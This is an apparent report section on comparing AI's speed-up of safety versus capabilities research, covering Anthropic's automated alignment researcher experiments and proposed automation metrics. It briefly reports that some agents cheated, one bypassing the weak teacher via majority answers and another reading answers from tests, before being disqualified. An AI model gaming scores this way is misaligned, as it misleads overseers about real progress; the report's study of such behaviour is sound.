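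Usage logs sorted by purpose would show whether safety researchers use AI more for reading and capabilities researchers more for code, but not how long the work would have taken without AI. Publication counts don't show this either, and both fields adopted the tools at about the same time, so there is no unaffected field for comparison. Counts would also miss research that companies withhold and include papers that AI systems produced with little effort and without adding much knowledge.

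### Anthropic's automated safety research

The closest evidence on AI's contribution to safety research comes from two experiments in which Anthropic gave agents a safety problem and a way to score their solutions.

The first concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for a future system whose work people can't fully judge. The agents' score, called the performance gap recovered, is

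(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (strong model's best possible result − weak model's result)

A score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reached its full potential.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Each copy had its own workspace and could share results with the others, and a remote server scored their ideas. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a slightly different suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers.

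The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics tasks, scoring 0.94, but it scored only 0.47 on code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the results on code worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there and used a simple scoring method, but it also warns that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

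Some agents also cheated. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, bypassing the teacher. Another ran code against tests to read off the correct answers. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with a study in which Claude agents trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents improved the models' scores while preserving their general abilities. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and in Petri, an automated audit with several turns of questions. On average, the agents' best ideas reduced the failures more than experienced researchers' ideas did. But if Anthropic selected the best ideas from the agents and not from the researchers, this comparison favours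 the agents.

The August study partly solves the sorting problem because its benchmarks measure safety separately and its agents had to keep general ability constant, but the April experiment does not solve it. Ren and colleagues found that scores on two question sets common in research on supervising stronger models closely track general ability. A method that helps a model learn more from poor teaching could also help a capabilities team with flawed training data.

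Neither experiment measures how much AI speeds up safety research, because both compare agents with people, while the ratio requires comparing researchers with and without AI tools. In the April experiment, the two researchers worked for about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days, while the agents worked for 800. Anthropic's chart also starts the agents' progress at the researchers' score, so it doesn't show how quickly the agents would have reached 0.23 without that starting point.

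These results are also not directly comparable with capabilities results such as the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's training-code test. The April score cannot exceed 1, so the largest possible improvement on the researchers' 0.23 was about 4.3-fold. The training-code score has no such limit, so its larger multiple does not show which field gained more.

A fair comparison would set a safety target and a capabilities target on the same small model. Skilled people would work towards each target with and without agents, using equal computing power, and the organisers would record the time taken to reach a fixed score. The result would still cover only problems that a program can score. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure, and acknowledges that most alignment problems lack one. In its technical account, Anthropic says the main bottleneck is moving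 from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. A trial that gives participants a finished evaluation would leave out that bottleneck, so it could overstate how much agents speed up safety research.

### Metrics that companies could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking AI research automation. Some would compare the two fields directly, and others would do so only if companies broke them down by team.

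| Metric | Could it show a gap between safety and capabilities? | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Yes, with enough safety tasks | Companies and outside testers |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and both together | Yes | Companies and outside researchers |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | No | Companies |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | No | Companies and outside testers |
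| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability | No, only the overall pace | Companies and outside analysts |
| 6. Staff surveys of AI use and productivity | Yes, if split by team | Companies |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | No | Companies, confidentially to governments |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Only if split by team | Companies |
| 9. Defects in AI-made work | Only if split by team | Companies |
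| 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | No | Companies, confidentially to governments |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of performance | Partly, since it counts staff by team | Companies and outside analysts |
| 12. How companies divide their compute | Only if safety is a category | Companies, or outsiders as estimates |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Only if split by field | Companies, confidentially to governments |
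| 14. What AI systems may do without approval | No | Companies |

Chan and colleagues recommend benchmarks and staff surveys as the easiest ways to compare the fields, with trials as a more demanding option. Companies already publish many benchmark results, but mostly for software engineering. They want more tests of safety work, such as examining models' internal workings or attacking their safeguards. Until those exist, a high average score mostly shows progress on tasks that both fields share.

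Staff surveys could also help separate the effect of literature tools. In the proposed survey, staff would report the speed-up on each type of task, including literature review, so a company could compare safety and pre-training teams on reading alone. The proposed time tracking also has a category for reading papers. Splitting that data by team would replace the guesses about what share of their time researchers in each field spend on the literature.

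Companies already ask some of these questions. Anthropic surveyed its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.5 could automate a junior researcher, but its later poll on output reported a single median for all its research teams. Its compute figures for July 2026 separate safety from other work but do not show how much time researchers saved.

Commercial secrecy hinders some of these metrics more than others. Chan and colleagues rate survey results as low in sensitivity, headcount and performance data as moderate to high, and the division of compute as high. They suggest that governments collect some of the sensitive figures through confidential reports and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. These totals would hide differences between companies but could still show whether safety teams across the industry were gaining less than other teams.

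Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. A company might understate automation for fear of regulation, and two companies might define a safety team differently. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire independent organisations to run surveys with a standard protocol. One such organisation could sort projects by the same rules at each company and report mixed projects separately.
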